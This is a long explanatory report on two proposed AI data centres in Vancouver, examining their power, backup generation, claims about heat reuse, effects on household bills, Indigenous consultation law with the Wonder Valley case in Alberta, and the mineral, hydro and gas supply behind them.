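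None of this changes the 150 megawatts, because a more efficient cooling system lets the operator run more chips on the same supply, and Telus intended to use all the power it could get.

### Backup generators

The CBRE brochure lists three generators at East 5th Avenue, two rated at 800 kilovolt-amperes and one at 900, with room for more. Together the three could supply at most about 2.5 megawatts, a tenth of the load Telus planned. They might keep the lights and some of the equipment running in a power cut, but not the whole centre.

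The number of extra generators the building would need depends on how much of its computing has to continue during a power cut. The 8-megawatt centre that Smith + Andersen describe has two 4-megawatt generators, so its backup supply is about as large as its load. At the same ratio, East 5th Avenue would need ten times its present generating capacity. An operator could use less if customers accepted that some jobs would stop.

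The brochure does not specify the generators' fuel. Most such generators burn diesel, and operators have to test them regularly, so neighbours would notice some noise and exhaust even in a year without power cuts. Maloney's proposed assessment would cover noise and air contaminants. Less information is available about the West Georgia project, which is at an earlier stage.

### Could the waste heat warm 150,000 homes?

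Telus said heat from the Vancouver centres would warm the equivalent of 150,000 homes. Westbank's chief executive, Ian Gillespie, told Daily Hive this was "effectively using every electron twice". Reusing the heat is a good idea, but the number of homes is hard to believe.

Running at full load all year, the two centres would give off about 1.1 million megawatt-hours of heat. That is about 7,400 kilowatt-hours for each of 150,000 homes, perhaps enough for a modest apartment. But the homes could use that much only if the networks captured all the heat and people needed as much of it in July as in January. In Phan Nay's less generous comparison, 150 megawatts of electricity is enough to heat about 85,000 B.C. homes. At that rate, all the heat from both Vancouver centres would warm only about 71,000.

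The problem is clearest in Mount Pleasant, where the heating network is too small to use all of a data centre's heat. In 2025 the city's False Creek utility produced 63,000 megawatt-hours of heat. A 26-megawatt data centre would give off about 228,000 megawatt-hours a year, or 3.6 times as much. Even if the utility took all its heat from the data centre, almost three-quarters of the centre's heat would be left over.

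The utility also has less reason than most to switch. It already gets 41,000 megawatt-hours a year by recovering heat from sewage, and replacing that with heat from servers would do little for the climate. Replacing the other 22,000 megawatt-hours would help more, since much of it comes from gas boilers that run in winter, but that is less than a tenth of the heat the data centre would give off. The city told Phan Nay that the extra heat could help the utility expand, which would raise the share it could use. The utility would have to more than triple its output to use all the heat, and would still have a surplus in summer.

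City staff seem to expect more heat than the network can accept. Their conditions require the building to offer its heat to the network first, and to send it to other equipment only when the network can't accept it. Westbank's study must also show how much heat there would be, at what temperature and at what times of year. Staff are right to ask for these details, which the 150,000 figure does not include.

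The downtown network is bigger but works at a higher temperature. *Order G-203-25* (2025), from the provincial utilities regulator, BCUC, describes a steam system supplied by six gas boilers with a combined capacity of 185.9 megawatts. Coolant usually leaves a chip far below boiling point. It could preheat the water going into the boilers, but warming cold water to 60 degrees takes only about 8 per cent of the energy needed to turn it into steam. Heat pumps can raise the temperature further, but this uses more electricity.

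Changing the downtown network from steam to hot water would make low-temperature heat much more useful. Creative Energy estimated that a full conversion would cost $422 million, and the regulator recommended against pursuing it for now because customers' rates could rise sharply. The company already has a hot-water network near the stadium, but it serves only four customers. The regulator's decision came nine months before Telus's announcement, and the plan the regulator accepted relied on gas boilers, electric boilers and renewable natural gas. Creative Energy may since have found a way to use the data centre's heat, but it would be adding a large new source while it expects total demand for its heat to fall by 5 to 12 per cent by 2040.

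McConnell, Creative Energy's president, expects the main benefit in winter. That is plausible, and using the heat in place of any gas would be a gain. His remark to Phan Nay that a surplus might arise in "extreme scenarios" is less convincing. The West Georgia centre would give off up to 100 megawatts of heat day and night, more than half the combined capacity of all six boilers. Offices and apartments need little heat on a summer afternoon, so a surplus would probably be normal for weeks or months at a time.

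McConnell has conventional cooling in mind for the surplus heat. If that means cooling towers, Telus's water estimate is too low. With the network at its present size, the surplus at East 5th Avenue alone would be at least 165,000 megawatt-hours a year, and removing it by evaporation would take nearly 250 million litres of water a year. Dry coolers would avoid this, but they need room on the roof, make noise and work less well in hot weather. They would also blow the heat into the neighbourhood, which residents near the site were worried about.

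### Would household bills rise?

Rieder's short answer to this question was "no". She acknowledged to Phan Nay that data centres put pressure on the system, but said that BC Hydro and the province would limit the centres' electricity, favour the projects that most benefited British Columbia and charge new centres a premium. The premium starts at 10 per cent above the standard industrial rate.

That last protection would not apply to much of this cluster. Rieder said Telus would pay standard commercial or industrial rates for the 85 megawatts it had already secured. If the existing arrangements stayed in place after Telus left, more than half of the planned 150 megawatts would carry no premium.

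Critics point to the United States. Daily Hive reports Earthjustice's argument that data-centre companies there often negotiate secret discounts with utilities, which then recover the cost from households. The standard rates Rieder described are not discounts of that kind, but households could still pay more if supplying a new customer cost BC Hydro more than the customer paid.

A utility has large fixed costs, such as dams and power lines. When it has power to spare, a new customer helps cover those costs and can lower everyone's rates. But if the utility has to build new supply at a higher cost, existing customers may have to pay the difference. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American states with faster-growing demand had tended to see smaller price increases. In the eastern United States, however, where supply was tight, the independent monitor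 of the PJM electricity market that year blamed data centres for much of a steep rise in the price of reserve capacity.

It is unclear whether the new centres would strain British Columbia's electricity supply. Daily Hive quotes BC Hydro as saying it takes a "managed and phased approach" to large new loads, which should reduce the risk of a sudden shortage. BC Hydro also expects to increase its supply by nearly 30 per cent. But it is planning that expansion because demand is growing, so the new centres would compete for power that the province has to pay to add.

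The two data centres in Vancouver would not cause a large increase in anyone's bill, though Rieder's flat "no" is more certain than the evidence allows. If supplying them cost BC Hydro one cent per kilowatt-hour more than they paid, the shortfall at 150 megawatts would be about $13 million a year. Spread evenly over all of BC Hydro's sales, that would add about $2.40 to the yearly bill of a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours. A five-cent gap would add about $12, or about $32 if it applied to all 400 megawatts that the province is offering to AI and data centres.

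## What do Indigenous rights have to do with the data centres?

Both Vancouver centres would stand on land that the Musqueam, Squamish and Tsleil-Waututh Nations never gave up by treaty. But Canadian law probably doesn't require anyone to consult them before Westbank fills an office building with servers. It requires much more when a government approves a mine, a dam or a large withdrawal of river water. The strongest Canadian case against an AI data centre on these grounds therefore comes from northern Alberta.

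### The duty to consult

The Crown, which here means the federal and provincial governments, must consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could harm their rights. This duty is based on section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. The Supreme Court of Canada explained how the duty works in a 2004 case about logging on Haida Gwaii.

A government owes the duty to consult even if a Nation has not yet proved its claim in court. How much the government must do depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. Notice and a chance to reply may be enough for a minor effect, but a serious one may require changes to the project. The duty does not give the Nation a veto. Companies don't owe this duty, although governments often leave them to handle most of the discussions with the Nation.

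A failure to consult can undo an approval. In January 2026 the B.C. Supreme Court quashed the forest minister's approval of a licence transfer after the Gitanyow Hereditary Chiefs challenged it, according to a legal bulletin on Mondaq. The Ontario Bar Association has argued that new data centres can also trigger the duty to consult, because they may affect access to land and fresh water.

Whether there is a constitutional duty to consult First Nations about a private building in a city depends largely on who makes the decision. The city council decides on rezoning, and in 2012 the B.C. Court of Appeal ruled that a city has no such duty of its own. That case also involved a private development, a shopping centre that the City of Salmon Arm had allowed near a reserve of the Neskonlith Indian Band.

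The Crown is involved in supplying the electricity, because BC Hydro is a Crown corporation. In 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada held that BC Hydro can owe the duty to consult, but that buying power from a long-standing dam did not trigger it because the contract would cause no new harm. On that reasoning, supplying a Vancouver building from existing dams probably wouldn't trigger it either. A new dam or power line that could harm a Nation's rights would trigger the duty, and so might a planning decision that leads to one, such as the province's decision to set aside 400 megawatts for AI and other data centres.

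Building on private land doesn't by itself remove the duty to consult. *Formal Technical Objection*, a comment filed with the federal impact assessment agency, says the developer Beacon AI relied on a finding by Alberta's consultation office that two of its data centres needed no formal consultation because they would be on private land. The objector replied that possible harm to rights triggers the duty, whoever owns the land. This is right in principle, since a plant on private land can still take water from a river where people fish. But it's hard to see what new harm a conversion at East 5th Avenue would do. Westbank's spokesperson told BetaKit that the site already has a data centre, which the project would upgrade.

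### Consent and the Declaration Act

Free, prior and informed consent is a higher standard than consultation alone. Under article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, governments must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before approving a project that affects their lands or resources. "Prior" means before approval, and "informed" means people know what the project would do. Lawyers disagree about whether a refusal should always stop a project.

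The article mentions minerals and water, so it clearly covers a mine or a dam. Its phrase "lands or territories" could also be read to cover a building in Vancouver, but that reading doesn't give the three Nations the legal power to block an office conversion.

British Columbia brought the UN standard into provincial law with the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act, which the legislature adopted unanimously on 28 November 2019, according to CFJC Today's *Eby called changes to Indigenous law ‘non-negotiable,’ but series of backdowns ensued* (2026). The Act commits the province to aligning its laws with the UN Declaration over time, but places no direct duty on a developer like Westbank.

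The effect on mining was much greater. In December 2025 the B.C. Court of Appeal ruled in favour of the Gitxaała and Ehattesaht First Nations, who had challenged a system that let prospectors register mineral claims without prior consultation. The court found the system inconsistent with the UN Declaration.

David Eby, then the premier, wanted to suspend parts of the Act in response. He argued that the ruling created an "untenable degree of legal uncertainty" by opening every provincial law to challenge, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. premier says reconciliation won't stop despite DRIPA suspensions* (2026). MacLeod (2026) reported in *BC Backs Off on DRIPA Amendments. For Now* that First Nations opposed the plan and that it might have brought down his government. In April Eby put off any change until at least October, according to The Narwhal.

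By then an election was under way, and Waters (2026) explained in *B.C.’s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue* that both main parties were campaigning against the Act. Eby's New Democrats lost on 24 October, a week after Vancouver's municipal vote. The incoming Conservative premier, Lorne Doerkson, had promised to repeal the Act, which he said had failed, but also to work with First Nations in a spirit of respect, according to Powless (2026) in *B.C. could turn into 'battleground' without DRIPA as road map*. *First Nations “Lawyering Up”as Repeal of DRIPA Moves Forward* (Fraser Valley News Network, 2026) reported that Doerkson told the new cabinet on 24 November to carry out the repeal.

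Repeal would remove one way to challenge provincial laws that fall short of the UN standard. It would not end the duty to consult, which a province cannot repeal because it comes from the constitution. *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson* (Depner, 2026) reports that Robert Phillips of the First Nations Summit warned of "dire" consequences but was still willing to work with Doerkson. More disputes would probably go to court, where judges would decide them one project at a time. The change matters a great deal for mines and power lines but hardly at all for the Mount Pleasant rezoning.

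### The three Nations in Vancouver

There is no readily available statement about the two centres by the Musqueam, Squamish or Tsleil-Waututh Nations, or record of Telus, Westbank or a government consulting the Nations. Talks may have taken place in private.

Westbank told BetaKit that both projects had gone through "extensive public consultation in the course of their rezoning". Public consultation would have given the Nations the same chance to comment as anyone else, which is much less than the Crown owes them when their rights are at stake. It's also doubtful that the consultation was extensive. An opinion article in The Tyee (2026) pointed out that the consultation on West Georgia Street covered an earlier plan, and the hearing on Mount Pleasant had not yet happened when Westbank made the claim.

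The city has committed to more than the law requires. In 2022 its council adopted a strategy, written with the three Nations, for applying the UN Declaration to the city's work. To follow that strategy, the council could ask the Nations about data centres before it votes, whatever happens to the provincial Act.

The Nations' silence is not evidence of support or opposition. They are major landowners and developers, and at least one, the Squamish Nation, has done business with Westbank. In 2019 its members voted to build Sen̓áḵw, a large rental housing development beside the Burrard Bridge, in partnership with the company.

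### Wonder Valley

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, wants to build a $70-billion AI data centre campus called Wonder Valley about 40 kilometres south of Grande Prairie, Alberta. Reports usually put its power at 7.5 gigawatts, but *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) gives nine. The site is in the territory of Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement that protects hunting, fishing and trapping. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, a Treaty 8 Nation with about 4,000 members, has reserve land near the Smoky River, the project's planned source of water.

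Chief Sheldon Sunshine told the Investigative Journalism Foundation that he learned of the project from social media, at the same time as the public. *O’Leary data centre faces setback in court* (Appel, 2026) reports that less than a week before the December 2024 announcement, a company director, Paul Palandjian, wrote to him asking for a meeting. Both accounts could be true if the letter didn't describe the project.

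The water licence is for up to six million cubic metres a year, according to the Alberta Environmental Appeals Board's *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation v Designated Director under the Water Act* (2026). News reports sometimes refer to a licence for 24 million cubic metres, which is what the finished campus would need, but that figure comes from a preliminary certificate, an earlier step towards a full licence. The Municipal District of Greenview, the local government, holds both. If the province grants the full licence, it will cancel the smaller one.

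The two amounts matter because Alberta treated them differently. According to *First Nation's lawsuit challenging license to divert water* (Mach, 2026), the province told Greenview that the larger withdrawal would require consultation with Sturgeon Lake, then issued the certificate in February 2024 even though nobody had consulted the Nation. For the smaller withdrawal, the province's Aboriginal Consultation Office decided that no consultation was necessary.

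The Nation told the appeals board that it had listed 57 water-related concerns in 2020 and 2021, when the province was consulting it about transferring the land to Greenview. It said officials replied that a later process would deal with environmental questions about water.

On 14 February 2025 the provincial minister for Indigenous relations told the Nation that nobody had applied for a licence. Greenview had applied four days earlier, according to the court record cited in *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front* (Walker, 2026). The province issued the licence on 7 April, and the Nation first saw the decision not to consult in January 2026, after the appeals board ordered disclosure.

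The board dismissed the Nation's appeal in April 2026. It accepted that members drink from the river and hunt and fish near the intake, but found that the licence did not "directly" affect the Nation. Greenview and the province had presented evidence that the withdrawal would take about 0.06 per cent of the river's yearly flow and less than 1 per cent of its daily flow. The Nation had presented no evidence of how that would cause harm. The board also said it had no power to decide whether the province had consulted properly.

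On the evidence so far, the Nation's complaint about the process is stronger than its complaint about the river. Even 24 million cubic metres would be only about 0.2 per cent of the yearly flow, though the effect could be larger when the river is low. But that small share doesn't explain why the province failed to notify the Nation about the larger withdrawal after saying that consultation was required. The province had advertised the application for the certificate online and in a local newspaper, and received no objections. This is only a partial answer, because the Nation had already sent in 57 concerns and advertising is a poor substitute for contacting it directly.

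The Nation asked the Court of King's Bench in October 2025 to review the licence. The developer, O'Leary Digital, tried to have the case thrown out because the Nation had not served it with the court papers. Justice Parminder Johal refused on 13 August 2026. O'Leary Digital had based its claim to the water on a 59-page agreement with Greenview, but had blacked out all except five pages. Johal found that the company's interest in the licence was "contingent and speculative".

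That ruling allowed the case to continue but did not cancel the licence or decide whether Alberta should have consulted. O'Leary Digital has appealed, and the court was due to hear the main case in December. The law firm Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues* (2026) advises developers to build relationships with Indigenous nations early and to take part directly in getting approvals.

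The Nation has since filed two more challenges (Weisberg, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation*). One is against the province's decision to exempt the campus from an environmental impact assessment. The other is against its decision to consult at the "lowest possible level", which gave the Nation 15 working days to respond to the project plans. Palandjian says the company has consulted in good faith from the start. But in 2025 he told Sunshine there was "no project" yet, which made it hard for the Nation to learn what it was supposed to comment on.

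### The argument in Edmonton

Sunshine raised the dispute at the Edmonton rally in early October. According to Appel, Sunshine asked what would happen when several projects operated in the same region for decades, and who was assessing their combined effects. He argued against judging each project in isolation.

This is a good answer to the appeals board's percentages, because a river can run short even when each of its many users takes a small share. Two other Treaty 8 Nations, Mikisew Cree and Athabasca Chipewyan, have been making a similar argument in court since 2020. They say that Alberta's consultation system considers effects only at a project's site and leaves out cumulative ones, according to JFK Law's *Alberta Court of Appeal Confirms that Systemic Challenge to Provincial Consultation Regime*. Alberta's Court of Appeal has allowed their case to go to trial.

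Speakers at the rally also connected data centres with fossil fuels. Elder Taz Bouchier compared Wonder Valley's use of water with the oil industry's plans to release treated tailings, the waste from oil-sands mining, into the Athabasca watershed. Sunshine said he understood why the province wanted a new market for its natural gas, but that development could not come "at any cost".

Heather McPherson, a federal New Democrat MP, said the government could support data centres but could not provide clean water to people who lacked it. She accused it of making billionaires wealthy at everyone else's expense.

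Anna Somers, who helped organise an earlier Edmonton rally, told CTV News that No AI Vancouver had inspired it and that many of the participants were students. She listed proper consultation with Indigenous peoples among their aims. The Vancouver campaign may have picked up its language about Indigenous resources through this network, though nobody has documented how.

### How Vancouver differs

| | Wonder Valley | The two Vancouver centres |
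|---|---|---|
| Power at full size | 7,500 MW | 126 MW |
| Water in a year | 6 million cubic metres licensed, 24 million planned | About 33,000 cubic metres, on Telus's figures |
| Site | Former provincial land in a 7,000-acre industrial zone | An office building and a downtown steam plant |
| Indigenous rights | Treaty 8 | Unceded territory, with no treaty |
| Main approval in dispute | Provincial water licence | City rezoning |

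Wonder Valley would use about 60 times as much power as the Vancouver centres and, when complete, over 700 times as much water. It would need 12 times as much water per megawatt, so its size explains only part of the difference in water use.

The absence of a treaty doesn't weaken the Vancouver Nations' rights. Where no treaty exists, a Nation may still hold Aboriginal title, a right to the land itself. In August 2025 the B.C. Supreme Court recognised Cowichan title to an area of Richmond, just south of Vancouver, that includes privately owned land. The case, which went to appeal, shows that private ownership in a city may not settle the question of title. But a title claim would concern who owns the land, whatever the building on it was used for.

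### First Nations that invest

Many First Nations want a share in energy development. When BC Hydro asked companies to propose new power projects in 2024, it required First Nations to own at least a quarter of each one. First Nations ended up owning about half of the wind and solar projects it chose that December. The Haisla Nation is the majority owner of Cedar LNG, a gas export terminal on the north coast.

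Ownership brings income for decades and a say in how a project is built. It also gives some Nations an interest in rising electricity demand, including from data centres. A campaign that treats every new project as imposed on Indigenous peoples overlooks the Nations that chose to take part.

Many First Nations want to own and control information about their members, along with recordings of their languages and traditional knowledge. Data centres in Canada could help with that, but only if the Nations controlled access. A Telus or Westbank data centre would not give them that control just by being in Vancouver.

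Sunshine told Appel that Sturgeon Lake supports responsible projects and wants enough information to "use our own judgment to agree with them or not". That is close to the idea of informed consent.

However, one Nation's agreement can't settle another's rights. In the Gitanyow case, the buyer of the forest licence was a company owned by the Kitsumkalum First Nation, but the minister still had to consult the Gitanyow.

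### Does the charge fit Vancouver?

Indigenous rights are a weak argument against the two data centres themselves. The buildings would not take land that a Nation now uses or draw water directly from a river, and no local Nation has objected on record. At the Edmonton rally, a chief described his own Nation's court case, but the available evidence from Vancouver includes nothing similar.

Protesters have a better case against the way governments are promoting data centres across the country. Alberta's handling of Wonder Valley shows how a province can divide a project into steps and leave a First Nation out of the early ones. British Columbia could do something similar by promising power to data centres before consulting the people affected by new dams and power lines. It would make sense for anyone in Vancouver to ask the Musqueam, Squamish and Tsleil-Waututh what they think before making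 that argument on their behalf.

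## How are minerals, gas and dammed rivers connected to a data centre in Vancouver?

Electricity is the main connection. British Columbia gets most of its electricity from dams, so dammed rivers would largely power a data centre in Vancouver. The connection to gas is less direct and depends on how BC Hydro meets the extra demand. The servers would also contain mined metals, but two centres of this size would barely change how much the world mines.

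### The metals in the building

| Part | Main materials | Canadian sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Silicon, copper, and small amounts of gallium, tungsten and tantalum | Very little, since most refining and manufacturing is in Asia |
| Servers and cooling | Steel, aluminium, copper, tin, gold | Copper and gold from B.C. mines, aluminium that B.C. smelts from imported alumina |
| Cabling and electrical equipment | Copper, aluminium, optical fibre containing germanium | B.C. copper, germanium from the smelter at Trail, B.C. |
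| Backup batteries | Lead, or lithium and graphite, sometimes with nickel and cobalt | Lead from Trail, lithium, graphite and nickel from Quebec |

Copper is the critical mineral these centres would need in bulk, because it carries power from the street to the chips. A frequently cited figure, from a Microsoft data centre in Chicago, is 27 tonnes per megawatt. At that rate, the two Vancouver centres would need about 3,400 tonnes. Designs vary a lot, so the real amount could easily be a third lower or a half higher.

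British Columbia mines more copper than any other province. Its largest copper mine, Highland Valley, near Kamloops, would take less than two weeks to produce the 3,400 tonnes the two centres would need. That is about 0.01 per cent of the roughly 27 million tonnes the world uses in a year, and the centres' demand would be spread over several years of construction.

B.C. ore is typically about 0.3 per cent copper, so a mine has to dig up and crush more than a million tonnes of it to get 3,400 tonnes of copper. Nearly all the rest becomes tailings, the wet waste that mines store behind dams. In 2014 the tailings dam at Mount Polley, a copper and gold mine in central B.C., failed and released about 25 million cubic metres of water and waste, much of which reached Quesnel Lake. However, nobody could trace the copper in a Vancouver server to a particular B.C. mine, because the province has no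 copper smelter and ships most of its concentrate to Asia.

The batteries would need less because they only have to run the centre for a few minutes, until generators start or the computers shut down safely. Five minutes at 126 megawatts is about 10 megawatt-hours, roughly what the batteries of 160 electric cars hold.

AI accounts for a small share of demand for most minerals, but not all. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that by 2030 the world's data centres could need copper and silicon equal to about 2 per cent of current demand, and gallium equal to 11 per cent. Gallium is used in power electronics and optical equipment, and China refines nearly all of the world's supply, mostly as a by-product of making aluminium. Concern about AI's use of minerals is therefore better founded for gallium supply than for copper mining in B.C. Some of the demand recurs because operators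 replace GPUs every few years, although the cabling lasts much longer.

### A grid built on two rivers

BC Hydro's own plants generated about 43 terawatt-hours in the year to March 2026, 99.7 per cent of it from dams, according to the utility's *2025/26 Annual Service Plan Report* (2026). The utility bought another 14 terawatt-hours from independent producers, whose plants include small hydro, wind, wood waste and some gas. The Columbia basin supplies about 35 per cent of BC Hydro's average generation and the Peace River about 33 per cent, according to the utility's *2026 Operations Update* (2026).

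Site C, in northeastern B.C., is the newest dam on the Peace River. BC Hydro finished it in August 2025 at a cost of about $16 billion. Its reservoir flooded 83 kilometres of the river valley and the lower reaches of several tributaries, covering farmland, wildlife habitat and places where Treaty 8 Nations hunted, fished and held ceremonies. In 2014, a federal-provincial review panel had concluded that the dam would significantly harm fish, wildlife and Indigenous use of the land. West Moberly First Nations fought the dam in court until they settled in 2023.

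A dam replaces moving water with a lake, which suits some fish and drives out others. It also blocks migration, so bull trout on the Peace River now depend on BC Hydro to catch them below the Site C dam and truck them upstream. Bacteria in newly flooded soil convert mercury into a form that builds up in fish, sometimes for decades.

The greatest change to the river's flow came much earlier, with the completion of the W.A.C. Bennett Dam in 1968. The dam created the Williston Reservoir and forced Tsay Keh Dene families from their homes. By holding back spring floods, it also helped to dry out lakes in the Peace-Athabasca Delta, more than 1,000 kilometres downstream in Alberta. Because Site C reuses the water stored at Williston, it can produce about 35 per cent as much energy as the Bennett Dam with 5 per cent of the reservoir area, according to BC Hydro's *Site C Aboriginal Group Communication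 Plan* (2026).

The Site C dam has already flooded its valley, and its power would go to other customers if a data centre were stopped. The protesters would do better to ask whether new customers make another dam more likely.

### Dry years

Electricity from dammed rivers also depends on the weather. B.C. has been in drought since the autumn of 2022, and BC Hydro's annual report shows the effect on the utility's supply.

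| Year to 31 March | Generation at BC Hydro's dams | Net trade | Net trade as a share of B.C. sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48.1 TWh | 6.0 TWh exported | 11% |
| 2023 | 46.1 TWh | 1.6 TWh exported | 3% |
| 2024 | 33.0 TWh | 13.6 TWh imported | 25% |
| 2025 | 40.9 TWh | 8.4 TWh imported | 15% |
| 2026 | 43.2 TWh | 4.3 TWh imported | 7% |

Between 2022 and 2024 the utility's hydro generation fell by 15 terawatt-hours, three times what Site C produces in a normal year. The two Vancouver centres would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year at full load. Drought can therefore affect the supply far more than the centres would, but they would add to any shortage. In the latest year they would have increased net imports by about a quarter.

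BC Hydro can profit from imports by buying power when it is cheap, keeping water behind the dams and selling when prices rise. Over the nearly six years to November 2024, B.C. imported 16 per cent more power than it exported, yet the exports earned 35 per cent more than the imports cost, according to a finding by the think tank Clean Energy Canada cited in BOE Report. In the driest year, however, the utility's net import bill was $1.35 billion.

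### Would the centres bring new dams closer?

The province is considering two more large dams. Daily Hive's *Power demand surge pushes B.C. government to consider building more massive hydroelectric* names Site E, also on the Peace, and a project on the Homathko River in the Coast Mountains. It attributes rising electricity demand to data centres, heavy industry, population growth, electric vehicles and electric heating. Chuck Wright, the Mount Pleasant resident who marched in June, had mentioned possible new dams when he told Phan Nay why he was opposed.

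At full load, the two Vancouver centres would use about 22 per cent of the Site C dam's yearly output, too little to justify building a dam on its own. But the 400 megawatts that the province has set aside for AI and other data centres, plus the 85 that Telus had already secured, could use about 4.2 terawatt-hours a year, which is most of Site C's output. The argument about dammed rivers is therefore much stronger against the province's whole data-centre allocation than against the two Vancouver centres.

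So far, though, BC Hydro has met rising demand by buying wind and solar power. In May it awarded contracts to four wind projects that will supply 3.5 terawatt-hours a year, according to the Government of B.C. (2026). Ten wind and solar projects from the previous round will supply nearly 5 more. The new wind farms will start operating in 2032 and 2033, several years after the West Georgia centre was supposed to open. A dam would take longer. At Site C, construction alone took ten years.

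Wind power alone is not enough, because a utility needs capacity as well as energy. Energy is the total electricity supplied over a year, while capacity is how much power the system can deliver at one moment. A data centre needs as much power on a still, freezing January evening as on a windy day in May. Dams are good at providing capacity, but BC Hydro can get more of it from its existing dams. It is adding a sixth generating unit at Revelstoke, on the Columbia River, which will provide 500 megawatts without flooding another valley. It is also planning large batteries.

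A utility can also avoid building capacity by making customers use less at peak times. Data centres that win power in the provincial competition must accept curtailment, meaning cuts when the system is short of power, according to BC Hydro's *2025 Integrated Resource Plan* (2026), an overview for a regional committee. Birnie (2026) reported that projects already in development could go ahead without applying, so this condition may not cover the 85 megawatts Telus had secured. Imposing it on Westbank's new partners would still be useful. Some training work can stop for a few hours if the operator has saved its progress.

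### How much of the growth comes from AI?

BC Hydro's *2025 Integrated Resource Plan*, which the provincial utilities regulator accepted on 27 October, forecasts that B.C.'s electricity demand will rise by 20 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. In November 2025, The Tyee's *Will BC Electrify Its Economy* put the expected rise by 2050 at about 27 per cent. The two figures may use different starting years, but that alone would not explain so large a change.

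The public summary of the plan attributes the growth to electrification, industry, and "emerging sectors such as AI and data centres", but does not give separate shares for LNG, mining or AI. A 50 per cent rise on last year's sales of 58 terawatt-hours would add about 29 terawatt-hours. To give a rough idea of each sector's contribution, the table compares that increase with what some of the largest projects could use if they ran at full load all year.

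| | Load | Electricity in a year | Compared with growth to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ksi Lisims LNG (proposed) | Up to 600 MW | 5.3 TWh | 18% |
| Cedar LNG | 214 MW | 1.9 TWh | 6% |
| Provincial allocation for AI and data centres | 400 MW | 3.5 TWh | 12% |
| The two Vancouver AI data centres | 126 MW | 1.1 TWh | 4% |

These are upper estimates, and the forecast may not include every project in full. The last two rows may overlap, because some of the Vancouver centres' power might have to come from the provincial allocation. The figure for Ksi Lisims, an export terminal planned near the Alaska border, is especially uncertain. The Narwhal reported that the terminal would use as much electricity as 250,000 homes, about half the amount in the table. Even so, two gas terminals could together use more electricity than all the data centres in the allocation, and several times as much as the two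 Vancouver centres.

Mining is harder to add because there is no public total for the planned mines. BC Hydro's chief executive, Charlotte Mitha, listed mining and LNG first when describing growth in industrial demand, according to EnergyNow (2026), an energy news website. She said that the largest industrial customer today uses 150 megawatts and that requests for new projects ranged from 300 to 600. The three Telus sites together would have matched that customer's demand but needed much less power than the new projects.

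BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* explains that the province exempts mines, LNG plants and other traditional industries from the competition for power that AI companies face. Data centres are therefore more likely to lose power to an LNG terminal than to displace one in the queue. The campaign group Dogwood objects to both uses in its public appeal, *BC Hydro scrounges for electricity to feed LNG, AI industries*, and argues that large customers should pay for the new plants and power lines they need.

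### The North Coast Transmission Line

The North Coast Transmission Line is the clearest example of public spending on minerals and gas, though it will not serve Vancouver. It will run west from Prince George, in central British Columbia, to Terrace, near the coast. A third phase would continue north to Bob Quinn Lake, close to Alaska. The Government of Canada's *North Coast Transmission Line* lists the line's intended customers as ports, LNG plants and critical-minerals mines in the Golden Triangle, a mining region in the province's northwest.

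The first two phases of the line will cover about 445 kilometres, based on lengths from BCER, the provincial energy regulator. Construction of the first phase began in September, and BC Hydro expects to finish it in 2030. The second should follow by the winter of 2032, according to the Government of B.C. (2026). The Ksi Lisims terminal needs the line, so it is unlikely to cause the demand growth that BC Hydro expects by 2030.

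The Narwhal reported that the first two phases would cost $6 billion, double the original estimate, and that the third had no estimate yet. In July the federal and provincial governments committed $3.9 billion to the first two. BC Hydro's customers will probably bear much of the remaining cost. An older rule required new industrial customers seeking more than 150 megawatts to pay for the generation and transmission needed to meet their demand above that level. In December 2025 a cabinet order exempted large projects in certain industries on the North Coast from this rule. The energy ministry confirmed to The Narwhal that all ratepayers would cover those costs instead.

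Telus's Vancouver sites would have avoided the same charge for a different reason: each was below 150 megawatts. Every project in the AI competition is also below that threshold, because the limit there is 145 megawatts. Protesters who fear that households will subsidise data centres have some reason to examine the threshold, although the North Coast exemption involves much larger loads.

First Nations may own half of the line. BC Hydro's *First Nations partnership* describes a plan for Nations along the route to become "50/50 equity partners" with the utility and share in decisions about construction. The first phase includes Lheidli T'enneh, Nadleh Whut'en and Stellat'en, and the second includes more Nations, such as Kitselas and Metlakatla. CFNR, a First Nations radio network, reported that seven signatories had agreed to non-binding terms worth more than $1.4 billion, including at least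 $450 million in construction contracts. The terms did not settle the final ownership shares. Eby's government had aimed to complete the agreements by the end of 2026, and its successor inherited that deadline.

The line is part of the same provincial system that would power a Vancouver data centre. The governments planned the line for mineral and gas exports, so it isn't evidence that AI is driving mining in the northwest. Some of the copper might end up in a data centre, but far more will go into buildings, vehicles and power grids.

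### Why a hydro-powered centre can still burn gas

Electricity from all of BC Hydro's plants mixes on the grid, so a customer cannot choose to use only power from dams. When demand rises, the extra power may come from gas even if most of the grid's power does not. BC Hydro can also meet the demand by exporting less, but buyers in Alberta or the United States may then burn more gas to replace those imports.

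In a dry year, B.C. imports electricity, so the data centre's connection to gas is easier to see. Alberta generates most of its electricity from gas, and gas plants supply much of the extra power in the western United States when demand rises. Imports at sunny or windy times can be much cleaner, so a fair estimate of emissions would need hourly figures.

BC Hydro is also keeping gas plants it had planned to stop using. It will continue to buy power from the McMahon plant in the northeast and has agreed to buy Island Generation, a 275-megawatt plant on Vancouver Island, according to *BC Hydro to buy Island Generation facility in British Columbia* (Swagath, 2026). A second EnergyNow (2026) article reports that BC Hydro justified keeping gas partly by citing growing demand across North America, largely from AI data centres. This is the best evidence of a connection between AI and gas in B.C.,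 but BC Hydro was referring to demand across the whole continent, and it also cited new mines in the province.

BC Hydro must supply only clean electricity by 2030, but the public will find its performance against that standard harder to follow. *BC Hydro scales back clean electricity reporting* (Waters, 2026) found that this year's annual report no longer included the result. The utility will publish it only in a separate sustainability report.

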